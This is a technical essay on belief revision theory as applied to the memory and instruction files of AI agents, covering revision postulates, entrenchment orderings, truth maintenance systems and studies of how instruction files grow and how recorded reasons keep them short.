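How someone writes a dependency between beliefs also affects how those beliefs are revised. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two independent beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the proposal and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

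The example file resembles Abe's beliefs because E7 is an instruction independent of E3. If the file instead contained "If the full suite takes 40 minutes, commit at most once a day", correcting E3 would be enough to end the daily limit.

### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

A memory entry may need changing because it was wrong when the agent wrote it or because the world has changed since. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that these two cases follow different rules. They kept "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and used "update" for information that the world has changed.

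In the standard illustration, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone reports that the object is a book, it follows that there is no magazine. If someone instead reports that a book has since been put on the table, the magazine may still be there. In both cases, "There is a book on the table" is consistent with the earlier belief, so the revision postulate of vacuity requires simply adding it, which implies that there is no magazine. That conclusion is correct in the first case but a mistake in the second, so an update must be able to violate the postulate.

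The same can happen in a project. Suppose an agent's notes state that exactly one of two servers, staging or production, runs the new database. If a colleague says staging runs it, the agent can conclude that production runs the old database. But if the colleague says they have just moved staging to the new database, production may be running it too.

Dates can distinguish revisions from updates. The agent stores the pair (*p*, *t*), meaning that *p* holds at time *t*, instead of *p* alone. A revision adds a fact about the original time, while an update adds one about a later time and leaves the earlier record unchanged. The record "The suite took 40 minutes in March" remains true if a developer later speeds up the test suite. But if someone misread the clock in March, the record is wrong, and so is anything the agent concluded from it at the time.

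An agent often can't tell which kind of change it has discovered. A measurement of eight minutes contradicts E3 whether the suite became faster or the old figure was always wrong. The project's history may show which happened, but Katsuno and Mendelzon's operation assumes that the world has changed. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part ii* (1994) concludes more generally that their notion of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

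### Repeated revision

The basic postulates describe a single change, but an agent's memory may change hundreds of times. The postulates don't require the agent's preferences after a revision to be related to its preferences before it. Almeida and Casals sort the proposals for repeated change by how much history they preserve. Some preserve none, some preserve all of it, and most preserve a record that influences later changes but isn't enough to undo earlier ones.

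Darwiche and Pearl proposed four conditions in 1997. In the table, *q* ⊢ *p* means *p* follows from *q*, and ⊬ means it doesn't.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* = *K* \* *q* | If later news implies earlier news, the earlier news makes no difference |
| DP2 | If *q* ⊢ ¬*p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* = *K* \* *q* | If later news contradicts earlier news, the earlier news leaves no trace |
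| DP3 | If *K* \* *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* ⊢ *p* | If *q* alone would lead the agent to believe *p*, learning *p* first doesn't prevent this |
| DP4 | If *K* \* *q* ⊬ ¬*p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* ⊬ ¬*p* | If *q* alone wouldn't lead the agent to reject *p*, it doesn't do so after the agent has learned *p* |

All four are based on the idea that learning *p* may raise the plausibility of situations in which *p* is true relative to those in which it is false. It shouldn't change the order of plausibility within either group.

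An ordinary memory file can easily violate DP2. Suppose that the file contains only E1 and E4, and a colleague reports that the suite takes 40 minutes. The agent adds this figure and deletes E4, the ten-minute limit, because the two conflict. The colleague then admits to having misread the clock and says that the suite takes eight minutes. Without the false report, the file would now contain E1, E4 and the correct figure. Instead, E4 is missing, and the file has no record that would lead the agent to restore it. To satisfy DP2 here, the agent would have had to keep E4 somewhere, with a note of why it was set aside.

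DP2 is less convincing when one piece of news contains two claims. Suppose the colleague first reported that the suite takes 40 minutes and needs a local database. The correction about the time contradicts that report as a whole, so under DP2 the agent should also forget about the database. An agent that stored the claims as two separate entries could keep the one nobody had questioned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians still disagree widely about how plausibility should change after a revision.

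### Kumiho's claim to satisfy the postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies this theory to an implemented memory system called Kumiho. Park's company sells Kumiho as a cloud service, so Park has a commercial interest in the formal claims.

Kumiho stores memories as named items, such as a user's colour preference. Each item has a series of versions that nobody can edit, and a movable tag marks the current one. The agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions. To revise an item, Kumiho adds a new version, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the tag. To contract by a fact, Kumiho removes the tag from every version that contains it, or marks the item as deprecated so that searches skip it. The old text stays available to the people who run the system.

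Park claims that these operations satisfy relevance, core-retainment and all the basic revision postulates except closure, which doesn't apply to belief bases. Park rejects Recovery and leaves open whether the operations satisfy the supplementary postulates. Three parts of the argument need a closer look.

**Consistency.** In Park's logic, a stored fact is a triple of item, property and value, and each triple is an atom that can't contradict or imply a different one. Park chose such a simple logic partly because some richer ones, used for formal ontologies, provably can't satisfy the AGM postulates. But this simplicity makes consistency very easy to achieve. A base that lists both "warm tones" and "cool tones" as the user's current preference is logically consistent. So is a base that contains E1, E3 and E4, since nothing in the logic connects a test run with a time limit. Park acknowledges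 that the agent has to find conflicts and decide which item to revise. E1 and E2 would also be different atoms if the agent stored them in different words.

**Vacuity.** In one of the paper's examples, a user who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones. Kumiho moves the tag, which removes "warm tones" from the belief base. This is sensible, but the two atoms don't contradict each other, so vacuity requires keeping both. The proof assumes that no tag has to move when there is no contradiction, whereas Kumiho's definition of revision always moves the tag. Park could fix this by declaring that an item has only one value at a time, but says that the present logic can't express such a limit in general. A fix still looks possible, because "not both" is an ordinary propositional statement for any particular pair of values. The proofs that rely on independent atoms would then need to change.

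**Relevance and core-retainment.** By default, one version of an item can hold several facts, and removing its tag removes them all. Suppose a version contains *A*, "The project uses pnpm", and *B*, "Releases go out on Tuesdays". When the agent contracts by *A*, it also loses *B*. Core-retainment requires some set of stored facts that doesn't imply *A* but does once *B* is added. No such set exists, because the facts are independent atoms, and a set of them implies *A* only if it contains *A*. Core-retainment therefore fails, and so does relevance, which is stricter.

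Park comes close to conceding this in the proofs. In the one for relevance, Park writes that "Adding *B* back does not by itself restore *A*", then argues that the removal is still connected to *A* because the two facts shared a version. But Hansson's postulates require a logical contribution, and being stored together isn't one. Park's statement of relevance also leaves out the requirement that *A*′ include everything the contraction kept, which makes it the same condition as core-retainment.

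Kumiho's behavior is closer to *package contraction*, which removes several sentences at once. Under the definitions of Fermé and colleagues, an agent that asks to remove both *A* and *B* has a reason to remove each, but in the example the agent asked to remove only *A*.

Park's argument about Recovery involves the same loss. In the paper's example, a version contains *A*, *B* and *C*. The agent removes *A* and later adds it back, but *B* and *C* don't return. Park presents this as a principled departure from Recovery, in line with Hansson's work. But Recovery fails here because Kumiho removed *B* and *C* along with *A*. If the three facts had been separate entries, an ordinary base contraction would have removed only *A*, and adding it back would have restored everything.

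Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in Park's test suite, which covers each claimed postulate. This is evidence that the program works as its designer intended in those scenarios, but it can't outweigh a counterexample that follows from the definitions.

The simplest remedy is to store one belief per item, which the paper already offers as a deployment option. A contraction then removes only *A*, and both of Hansson's postulates hold. This also helps with revision, because when a version holds several facts and one changes, the agent has to copy the others into the new version, and any fact it fails to copy drops out of the belief base.

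Some of Kumiho's most useful features don't depend on the proofs. Someone running the system can look up what the agent believed on a given date, or move a tag back to an earlier version. The system can also follow dependencies to find decisions that may need review, such as a colour palette chosen to suit the old preference, but only if someone recorded the dependency when the decision was made.

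## Why some entries resist removal

In belief revision theory, the *entrenchment ordering* ranks beliefs by which to give up last, and a belief should rank high because it is useful or informative. A memory entry can also have *entrenchment*, or resistance to removal, for other reasons. No one has judged E5 in the example file worth keeping, but it survives because nobody remembers the broken logger that prompted it.

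### How an ordering decides what goes

Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson worked out the ordering in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea was that a law of nature should generally be harder to give up than a single factual statement because it explains more. In the table, *p* ≤ *q* means that *p* is at most as entrenched as *q*.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
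|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r* | The ranking is consistent from one comparison to the next |
| Dominance | If *p* ⊢ *q*, then *p* ≤ *q* | No statement ranks above something that follows from it |
| Conjunctiveness | *p* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) or *q* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) | "*p* and *q*" ranks at least as high as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, then *p* ∉ *K* exactly when *p* ≤ *q* for all *q* | Statements the agent doesn't believe rank lowest |
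| Maximality | If *q* ≤ *p* for all *q*, then *p* ∈ Cn(∅) | Only truths of logic can rank highest |

When the agent contracts by *p*, it keeps a belief *q* exactly when *p* ranks strictly below "*p* or *q*". (If *p* is a truth of logic, the agent keeps everything.)

Suppose the ten-minute limit in E4 is fixed, so the agent has to give up the combined statement "E1 and E3". Suppose also that E3 ranks below E1.

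1. "E1 and E3" implies each of its parts, so by dominance it ranks no higher than either.
2. By conjunctiveness it ranks at least as high as one of them. It therefore ranks level with the weaker part, E3.
3. "(E1 and E3) or E1" is equivalent to E1, which ranks above "E1 and E3", so E1 stays.
4. "(E1 and E3) or E3" is equivalent to E3, which ranks only level with "E1 and E3", so E3 goes.

If E1 and E3 ranked equally, the agent would lose both. These orderings produce exactly the partial meet contractions that also satisfy two supplementary postulates about giving up conjunctions.

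The rule needs a rank for every combination of statements, including many that no entry states. In *Just Because*, Rott asks how to derive those ranks from priorities among the entries. Counting the entries that support a statement doesn't work, because it violates conjunctiveness. For example, E4 and E5 are each supported by one entry, but no single entry implies both, so the conjunction "E4 and E5" would rank below both E4 and E5.

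Most instruction files assign no priorities, which causes another problem. A common method ranks a statement by the weakest entry in the best argument for it. Without priorities, every statement except the truths of logic ranks the same, and the contraction rule removes far too much. Dropping E5 would also drop the unrelated E4, because "E5 or E4" would rank no higher than E5. Rott prefers to compare the sets of entries that the agent could keep, judging each set by the most important entry it lacks. This would save E4 but leave some pairs of statements unranked relative to each other.

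### Four criteria that disagree

Memory entries could be ordered by recency, evidence, number of dependents or source. Suppose a developer timed the test suite and wrote E3 in March, the team's lead set the limit in E4 in April, and the agent added E5 in May. Suppose also that a new measurement confirms that the suite takes 40 minutes.

| Criterion | Ranking, hardest to remove first | If either E3 or E4 must go |
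|---|---|---|
| Recency | E5, E4, E3 | E3 goes |
| Evidence | E3, E5 (E4 has no rank) | Undecided |
| Number of dependents | E3, then E4 and E5 level | E4 goes |
| Source (lead, then developer, then agent) | E4, E3, E5 | E3 goes |

**Recency** protects E5 most, although E5 is the only one of the three entries that is out of date. Logicians disagree about how much protection a new belief deserves. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) contrasts natural revision, in which a new belief soon becomes as easy to remove as any other once something newer arrives, with radical revision, which makes it permanent. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang, in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that in an unchanging world information should be preferred for its reliability, not its recency. The speed of a test suite does change, so a later measurement should replace E3. But dates mainly help to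 choose between entries on the same subject, and E3, E4 and E5 are about different subjects.

**Evidence** supports E3 and counts against E5, since the logger works again. It can't rank E4, because a time limit is neither true nor false. The first three conditions in the table above imply that any two statements are comparable, so evidence alone doesn't give the complete ordering they require.

An entry's past usefulness is also a kind of evidence. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) combines it with age, redundancy, frequency of access and several other features in one score. The score always produces a ranking, but whoever sets the weights decides in advance which criterion takes priority. Frequency of access is also uninformative for a file that loads in full, because the agent reads E5 as often as E1. *MEMOIR* (2026) sensibly lets a memory keep the credit it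 has earned only while it preserves the evidence that earned it. A merged memory inherits credit from the originals only after a judge confirms that the merged text is sufficient.

E3 has the advantage in **dependents** because E7 relies on it, but the file doesn't record that link. The system described in *PACMI* stores such links as a graph, which connects evidence to a memory, the memory to a claim, and the claim to a decision such as booking a hotel. A program could use the graph to count an entry's dependents. A high count means that removing the entry will take more work, but doesn't make the entry more likely to be right. If E3 were false, its dependents would be a reason to correct it sooner.

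An entry's **source** can make it resist removal because the source is reliable or because it has authority. *Belief Reconfiguration*, by Konieczny, Perrotin and Pino Pérez, assesses each source by comparing its messages with those of an oracle that is never wrong, then gives priority to the more reliable sources. Running the code can serve as a rough oracle for many facts about a project, but not for E4, because the lead who set that limit wasn't reporting a fact.

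Ranking all three entries by authority would remove E3, which is true, and the suite would still take 40 minutes. Facts and instructions therefore probably need separate rankings. Facts can be ranked by evidence and date, and instructions by authority. Here, E3 should stay, and someone with the authority to change E1 or E4 should do so.

### How long instructions last in real projects

Most instruction files have no ordering, so which instructions survive depends on the habits of the people and agents who edit them. Chakrabarti studied this by following 247,694 instructions through the histories of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and similar files in 1,867 public projects. A program split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. In a hand-checked sample, all the program's matches were correct, and it found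 93% of the true matches.

The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226%, but the median file with more than one version grew by only 19%. One file in ten ended with about 131 or more instructions, compared with the median of 39. Among projects with more than one version, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them.

Wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of removals, or 84,233 instructions. Maintainers deleted another 40,355 in smaller edits. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12.

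The files then started growing again. In 52 files with a long enough history, the median number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit before the first rewrite and 4.8% after it. Ten commits after the rewrite, the files were still about 61% smaller than before. Some of the new growth seems to have restored instructions that rewrites shouldn't have removed. Of the instructions added back to a file, 60% had been removed by a rewrite.

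Outside rewrites, the chance that someone deletes an instruction falls as the instruction gets older.

### From a falling chance of deletion to a growing file

Chakrabarti measures an instruction's age in commits that change its file. Let *h*(*k*) be the chance that someone deletes the instruction at the *k*-th such commit after its addition, given that it is still there. The model is

*h*(*k*) = *s* · e^(−*bk*)

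where *s* is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and e^(−*bk*) is the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for it. The fitted values are *b* = 0.222 and *s* = 0.072, so the chance of deletion halves about every three commits.

The growth result follows in three steps:

1. The sum of *h*(*k*) over all future commits is *s* / (e^*b* − 1), or about 0.29.
2. The chance that someone ever deletes the instruction can't be greater than this sum, so at least 71% of instructions stay forever. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit, (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × …, gives the exact figure, 74.5%.
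3. If each commit adds *A* instructions, about 0.745*A* of them are permanent. After *t* commits the file therefore holds about 0.745*At* instructions, plus a roughly constant number of recent ones that someone will still delete.

With four additions per commit, a file would have about 300 instructions after 100 commits and 600 after 200. If each instruction's chance of deletion instead stayed at 3% per commit, the file would level off at about 133 instructions.

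This result requires the chance of deletion to fall fast enough that the sum in the first step is finite. If the chance were proportional to 1/*k*, for example, it would still fall, but the sum would be infinite and every instruction would eventually be deleted.

Chakrabarti compared five possible curves, and in the main analysis the geometric one fitted much better than the rest. That analysis fits each project separately before combining the results. In a simpler estimate, which covers ages up to 50 commits, the chance halves only about every 16 commits. Projects differ widely, so the two figures may be compatible. The gap could also mean that the decline slows with age, in which case 74.5% is too high.

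### Is forgetting the cause?

Chakrabarti explains the growth by forgetting. The argument has four premises:

1. Adding an instruction costs little, so people and agents keep doing it.
2. Removing one safely requires knowing why someone wrote it, because testing every combination of entries is impractical.
3. The chance of recovering that reason shrinks by a fixed proportion with each commit.
4. Maintainers delete an instruction only when they know the reason for it and find that the instruction is unnecessary.

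The data support the first premise well. Larger files received only slightly more additions than smaller ones, so files don't stop growing just because they are long. The evidence for the second premise is indirect. The person who wrote an instruction was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people were. Authors probably remember their own reasons better, but they may also feel freer to delete their own work.

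The third premise is the weakest, because the study infers the rate of forgetting from the deletions that forgetting is supposed to explain. Only 0.9% of the instructions contain a phrase such as "because" or "so that", which shows that most reasons are missing from the text but not how quickly people forget them.

The fourth premise does not hold for rewrites, in which people remove dozens of instructions without considering each one. The 74.5% estimate excludes rewrites, so it applies only to a file that nobody rewrites. In real files, rewrites removed twice as many instructions as individual deletions did. The study also does not show that growing files stop agents from working. Among 1,018 commit messages for rewrites, 5% mentioned that the file was too long, and none reported that it had stopped working.

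There is also a simpler explanation for the falling chance of deletion. Maintainers may remove bad instructions early, leaving older ones that are more useful on average. Suppose that nobody forgets anything, a quarter of new instructions are bad, and maintainers delete a fifth of the remaining bad ones at each commit. The useful ones all stay. This invented case produces almost the same curve as the fitted model:

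| | Fitted model | Nobody forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion at the 1st commit | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| At the 5th commit | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| At the 10th commit | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Instructions that stay forever | 74.5% | 75% |

The file grows at the same rate in both cases, but in the second it grows because it gains useful instructions.

Chakrabarti tested a version of this objection in which instructions vary smoothly in how likely people are to delete them. This version fitted badly in the main analysis, but in a second analysis it fitted nearly as well as the geometric curve (0.54 against 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit). It also includes no group of instructions that nobody will ever delete, so the test doesn't rule out the case in the table.

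Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Older instructions are less likely to be removed than newer ones, but they should be more likely to go if instructions were removed mainly because they had gone stale. The effect of age also remains after adjusting for file size, but it should vanish if maintainers simply had a fixed amount of time to spread over a growing file.

The field data are therefore compatible with forgetting but can't establish it. Chakrabarti's experiments with comments that record reasons test the idea more directly.

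### When an agent acts on its own wrong notes

An unearned entry can hinder an agent as well as take up space. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) documents a case in which an agent's own notes held it back. Joel Zhang, an engineer who doesn't work for Google, had Gemini play *Pokémon Blue*. The project covered two runs through the game, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*.

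*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's account of *context poisoning*. Something Gemini had made up got into its list of goals, and it kept pursuing goals it could not achieve. Google also observed that once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

A later commentary, *On getting unstuck*, describes a similar pattern in Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red*. The writer asked Claude Opus 4.7 what the times it got stuck had in common, and the model answered that it had written down a false belief and then acted as though it were true. This answer is only a model's interpretation of past runs. Neither case includes a comparison run without the false note, so it's unclear how much the notes slowed the agents.

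Deleting a false note might not be enough, even if the model stops using the retracted belief. Suppose the agent follows E5 for a month and puts print() in twenty files. Someone then deletes E5. When the agent next looks through its past sessions for lessons, it finds twenty successful tasks that used print() and writes E5 again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term *error reproduction* for a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes the agent's actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and the agent later draws the same lesson from that record. Deleting the lesson does not change the record or remove any other lessons the agent has already drawn from it.

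### Discarding lessons after use

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps records of what it did on each task and whether it succeeded, but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It can read them directly or have a language model turn them into advice: patterns of action from successes, a general strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. It chooses among these four options mainly by how well each has worked on similar tasks. It discards any advice after the task.

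In an invented example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. It retrieves records of three failed attempts at similar tasks, including one where it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up. From these it writes a few warnings, such as not to heat an object it isn't holding. The agent starts its next task with the records but without the warnings.

The experiments used text-based household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested the agent on new tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over the three kinds of task.

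| What the agent can look up | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Records | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Records and stored lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Records, with lessons discarded after use | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

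Every kind of memory beat no memory on average, but adding stored lessons to the records lowered the average by about four points. Discarding lessons gave the best average and needed the fewest calls to a language model. Its advantage over keeping both records and lessons was large for Llama but almost absent for Gemma, the strongest of the three models. Stronger models may therefore gain less from the method.

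In a narrower comparison, the only difference was whether the agent kept the advice it had written. Discarding the advice worked better in all four settings tested. On household tasks, it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% with Llama, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% with Qwen.

These results are evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but not that errors reproduce, because a correct lesson can also mislead an agent that applies it to the wrong task. To look for reproduction, the researchers flagged lessons if the success rate was at least five points lower when they were retrieved. In most of the six settings examined, lessons that came from records made under a flagged lesson were flagged more often, by as much as 55 points. The same pattern could arise if agents retrieved the same lessons on harder tasks and failed more often because of the difficulty. The researchers also had no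 group sizes for these figures and no account of how the error margins were calculated, so they treat the result only as an association.

Discarding every lesson also loses the good ones, which can be valuable. On 30 tasks that involved operating apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without any supplied skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, that is about five more tasks completed with correct skills and one fewer with incorrect ones. Screening is one way to keep the good lessons. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before storage, success in the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons. But permanently giving the approved lessons to the agent that normally discarded its advice lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

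Discarding after use suits lessons that an agent inferred and could infer again. It doesn't suit E1 or E4, because the agent can't work out from its records what a person will want in future. Even inferred lessons leave traces in the actions they influenced, so an error can return through those traces after the lesson is discarded. The agent also needs its records to infer a lesson again, but Claude Code by default deletes old transcripts and keeps the notes.

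## Recording the reason for an entry

In the example file, E3 records that the test suite takes 40 minutes, and E7 limits the agent to one commit a day for that reason. Suppose a developer cuts the test run to four minutes and someone corrects E3. E7 stays in the file, and the agent keeps committing once a day even though the reason for the limit no longer holds. A *justification* is the recorded reason for an entry, including the other entries it depends on. If the file contained justifications, a program could find every entry that a correction affects.

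### Doyle's truth maintenance system

A *truth maintenance system* stores justifications and uses them to work out which statements currently hold. Jon Doyle published one in 1979. A separate program does the reasoning and reports each inference to the system. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) gives a simplified definition, in which each statement is a *node* and each justification of a node has an *inlist* of nodes that must hold and an *outlist* of nodes that must not. A node is *in* if at least one of its justifications meets both conditions. Otherwise it is *out*, which doesn't mean that it is false. Nodes can stand for rules and goals as well as beliefs, so the method also works for instructions.

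Part of the example file might have these justifications:

| Node | Inlist | Outlist |
|---|---|---|
| A developer timed the suite at 40 minutes in March | Empty | Empty |
| E3 "The full suite takes 40 minutes." | The March timing | A later timing differs |
| E7 "Commit at most once a day." | E3 | Empty |
| E5 "Report progress with print()." | Empty | The logger works |

A node whose lists are both empty is a *premise* and is always in. At first E3, E5 and E7 are in too. When the suite drops to four minutes, the system relabels the nodes in three steps:

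1. The agent adds "A later timing differs" as a premise, so that node comes in.
2. This node is in E3's outlist, so E3 goes out.
3. E3 is in E7's inlist, so E7 goes out.

E5 goes out in the same way once someone records that the logger works. E7 would stay in if it had a second justification, for example that the team's reviewer reads commits only once a day.

The system keeps the justifications of nodes that are out. If the agent finds that the new timing covered only some of the tests, it withdraws that timing, and both E3 and E7 come back in. An ordinary memory file can't restore the entries this way, because it keeps no record of what was deleted.

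An entry can't be supported by reasons that depend on it. Suppose the agent follows E5 in twenty files and then cites those files as a reason for E5. Once the logger works, only the files still support E5, and they depend on it, so E5 goes out. This rule would break the cycle of error reproduction if the agent had recorded E5 as its reason for using print().

Doyle's system relies on the reasoning program to declare which nodes conflict. A procedure called *dependency-directed backtracking* then traces the conflict to its sources and gives up one that depends on an outlist, but never a premise. This can make the file consistent by giving up a true entry. Suppose that nobody has timed the suite since March, that E1 and E4 are premises, and that the agent declares that they conflict with E3, which is true. Only E3 has an outlist, so the procedure has to give it up. It does so by creating a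 justification for "A later timing differs", although there was no later timing.

### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system represents one state of affairs at a time, so an agent that doubts the new timing can't easily compare what follows from each figure. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) allows this comparison by giving every statement a *label* that lists the smallest sets of assumptions supporting it. KB-Reducer later used the same kind of label. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is called a *nogood*, and no label may include it.

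Take three assumptions:

- **A:** the March timing of 40 minutes is right for the current suite.
- **B:** the new timing of four minutes is right for the current suite.
- **C:** the reviewer reads commits only once a day, which is a separate reason for E7.

The system then computes these labels, along with the nogood {A, B}:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| E3 "The full suite takes 40 minutes." | {A} |
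| "The full suite takes four minutes." | {B} |
| E7 "Commit at most once a day." | {A}, {C} |

E7 holds whenever the agent's current assumptions include one of the sets in its label. It holds under {A} and under {B, C}, but not under {B} alone. If C didn't exist, E7 would lose its only reason when the agent replaced A with B. The agent can switch between A and B without relabelling anything.

Labels also limit the damage from an unresolved conflict. If E1, E3 and E4 are assumptions and together form a nogood, the conflict affects only conclusions that need all three. E7 needs only E3, so the agent can still use it.

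The drawback of de Kleer's method is the number of assumption sets it may have to track. With *n* assumptions there are 2^*n* possible sets, and DeCoste (1991) reports that the labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. De Kleer recommends the method for tasks that require many alternative solutions, and notes that systems like Doyle's are designed to find one. An agent that is about to commit code usually needs only one answer, so Doyle's simpler design is probably the better fit for most memory files.

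Both systems treat statements as symbols without content, so neither could infer from the wording that E7 depends on E3. The agent or a person has to record the link. Some newer memory systems use the term "truth maintenance" without recording such links. Sultan and colleagues apply it to one phase of NeuSymMS, but their published data format has no field for the facts on which another fact depends. If a user moves house, the system replaces the old address but has no record that a commuting preference depended on it.

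### Foundations and coherence

Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs need recorded reasons. In the *foundations* approach, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. Doyle's system is the standard example. In the *coherence* approach, for which AGM is the standard example, the agent keeps any belief that fits with its others, whatever its origin, and changes its beliefs as little as possible when it learns something new.

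The coherence approach does not require removing E7, because "Commit at most once a day" is compatible with a four-minute test run. The foundations approach removes E7 as soon as the last reason for it is gone.

Doyle summarises the case for coherence, which comes mainly from Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors. Experiments show that people rarely remember why they believe something. Keeping track of reasons takes a lot of work, and giving up every belief whose reason is lost wastes information. Gärdenfors also argues that recording reasons is unnecessary, because they can sometimes be reconstructed from an entrenchment ordering.

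The case for foundations is that reasons can explain a belief and show when to drop it. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives an example that seems to support this side. When a measuring instrument turns out to be faulty, people have to give up the beliefs that came from it, so they need to know which beliefs those are. To the objection that reasons take too much work to maintain, Doyle replies that an entrenchment ordering detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to update. Doyle's system is also designed to change as few beliefs as possible, so the two approaches differ less than their supporters suggest.

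Another weakness of coherence is that two sets of beliefs can be equally coherent and still contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the alternative systems objection. The objection is about what justifies a belief, not how to revise one, but it applies to memory files too. A file that records a 40-minute test suite and a limit of one commit a day is as coherent as one that records a four-minute suite and no limit, and only timing the suite can show which is right.

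The argument from human memory is weak for agents, since a program can store a reason as easily as the entry itself. The argument about waste is stronger. Fewer than one in a hundred of the instructions in Chakrabarti's field study contained a reason, so a strict foundations rule would delete almost all of them. The sensible compromise is to keep entries that have no recorded reason and review those whose recorded reason no longer holds.

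### Comments that only the maintainer reads

Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reasons for instructions keeps instruction files short. The idea comes from programming, where comments explain the code to the next programmer and the computer ignores them. In the experiments, one model, the *maintainer*, edited a list of instructions, and another, the *executor*, followed it. The software removed the comments containing the reasons before the executor read the list.

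To measure excess size, Chakrabarti needed tasks with a known minimum cover, the smallest set of instructions that does as well as any set can. IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks, has instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of paragraphs. Chakrabarti inverted it in three steps:

1. Hide the instructions from the maintainer and use them as the reference set.
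2. Keep the checking programs as hidden requirements.
3. Have a stronger model reduce the task to a vague objective, such as "draft a product announcement".

The maintainer then has to rebuild the instructions by trial and error. In each round, the executor does the task with the current list, and the software checks the response against two hidden requirements. If the response fails a check, the maintainer gets a vague complaint, such as that the number of sentences is wrong. The maintainer can add or delete instructions but not reword them. A fresh maintainer takes over each round, so it can learn about earlier rounds only from the list and its comments.

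The reference sets contained 2.2 instructions on average. The executor met 85.6% of the hidden requirements with them and 22.2% without any instructions. Removing instructions one at a time showed that about 17% were unnecessary, so the reference sets are close to the minimum but slightly too large.

The main experiment ran for 51 rounds on 184 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles:

| What the maintainer could read | Final number of instructions | Excess size | Requirements met |
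|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments by earlier maintainers of the same list | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Comments removed nearly all the excess without reducing performance. Maintainers with comments also rewrote the whole list less often, 0.14 times per task instead of 0.41.

But 44.0% is only about half of what the reference sets achieved. The commented lists were the right length on average but did not contain all the right instructions. Their individual lengths also varied widely. In a shorter experiment of 15 rounds, 38% of the commented lists ended at exactly the reference size, 36% were too short, 15% were too long, and 10% were empty.

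### What made the comments work

The shorter experiment also tested why comments help. Its figures aren't directly comparable with those above because it measured excess against the reference sets with their unnecessary instructions removed. The lists ended 56.0% too large without comments, 12.7% too large with them, and 35.9% too large when maintainers wrote comments that nobody later read. Writing comments therefore gave almost half the benefit on its own, perhaps because having to state a reason makes a model consider the change more carefully.

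Comments from other tasks reduced the excess to about zero, but the share of requirements the executor met was then about five percentage points lower than with the right comments. The irrelevant comments apparently led maintainers to delete or leave out needed instructions. A short list alone is therefore weak evidence of good maintenance.

The format of the comments mattered too. Each one followed a fixed pattern that recorded the failure behind the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, the evidence for it, what would refute it, and which guesses earlier rounds had ruled out. Free-form comments gave almost no benefit. The excess was 83.6% with free-form comments, 84.1% with no comments and −6.0% with the fixed pattern. Chakrabarti settled on this pattern after trying five others, so some of its advantage may be specific to this kind of test. It did carry over to two benchmarks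 based on coding conventions and real user requests, where the commented lists ended smaller than those of two existing methods, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet.

Hiding the comments from the executor also helped. When the executor could usually read them, the lists ended up 28.5% too large instead of about the right size, and performance didn't improve.

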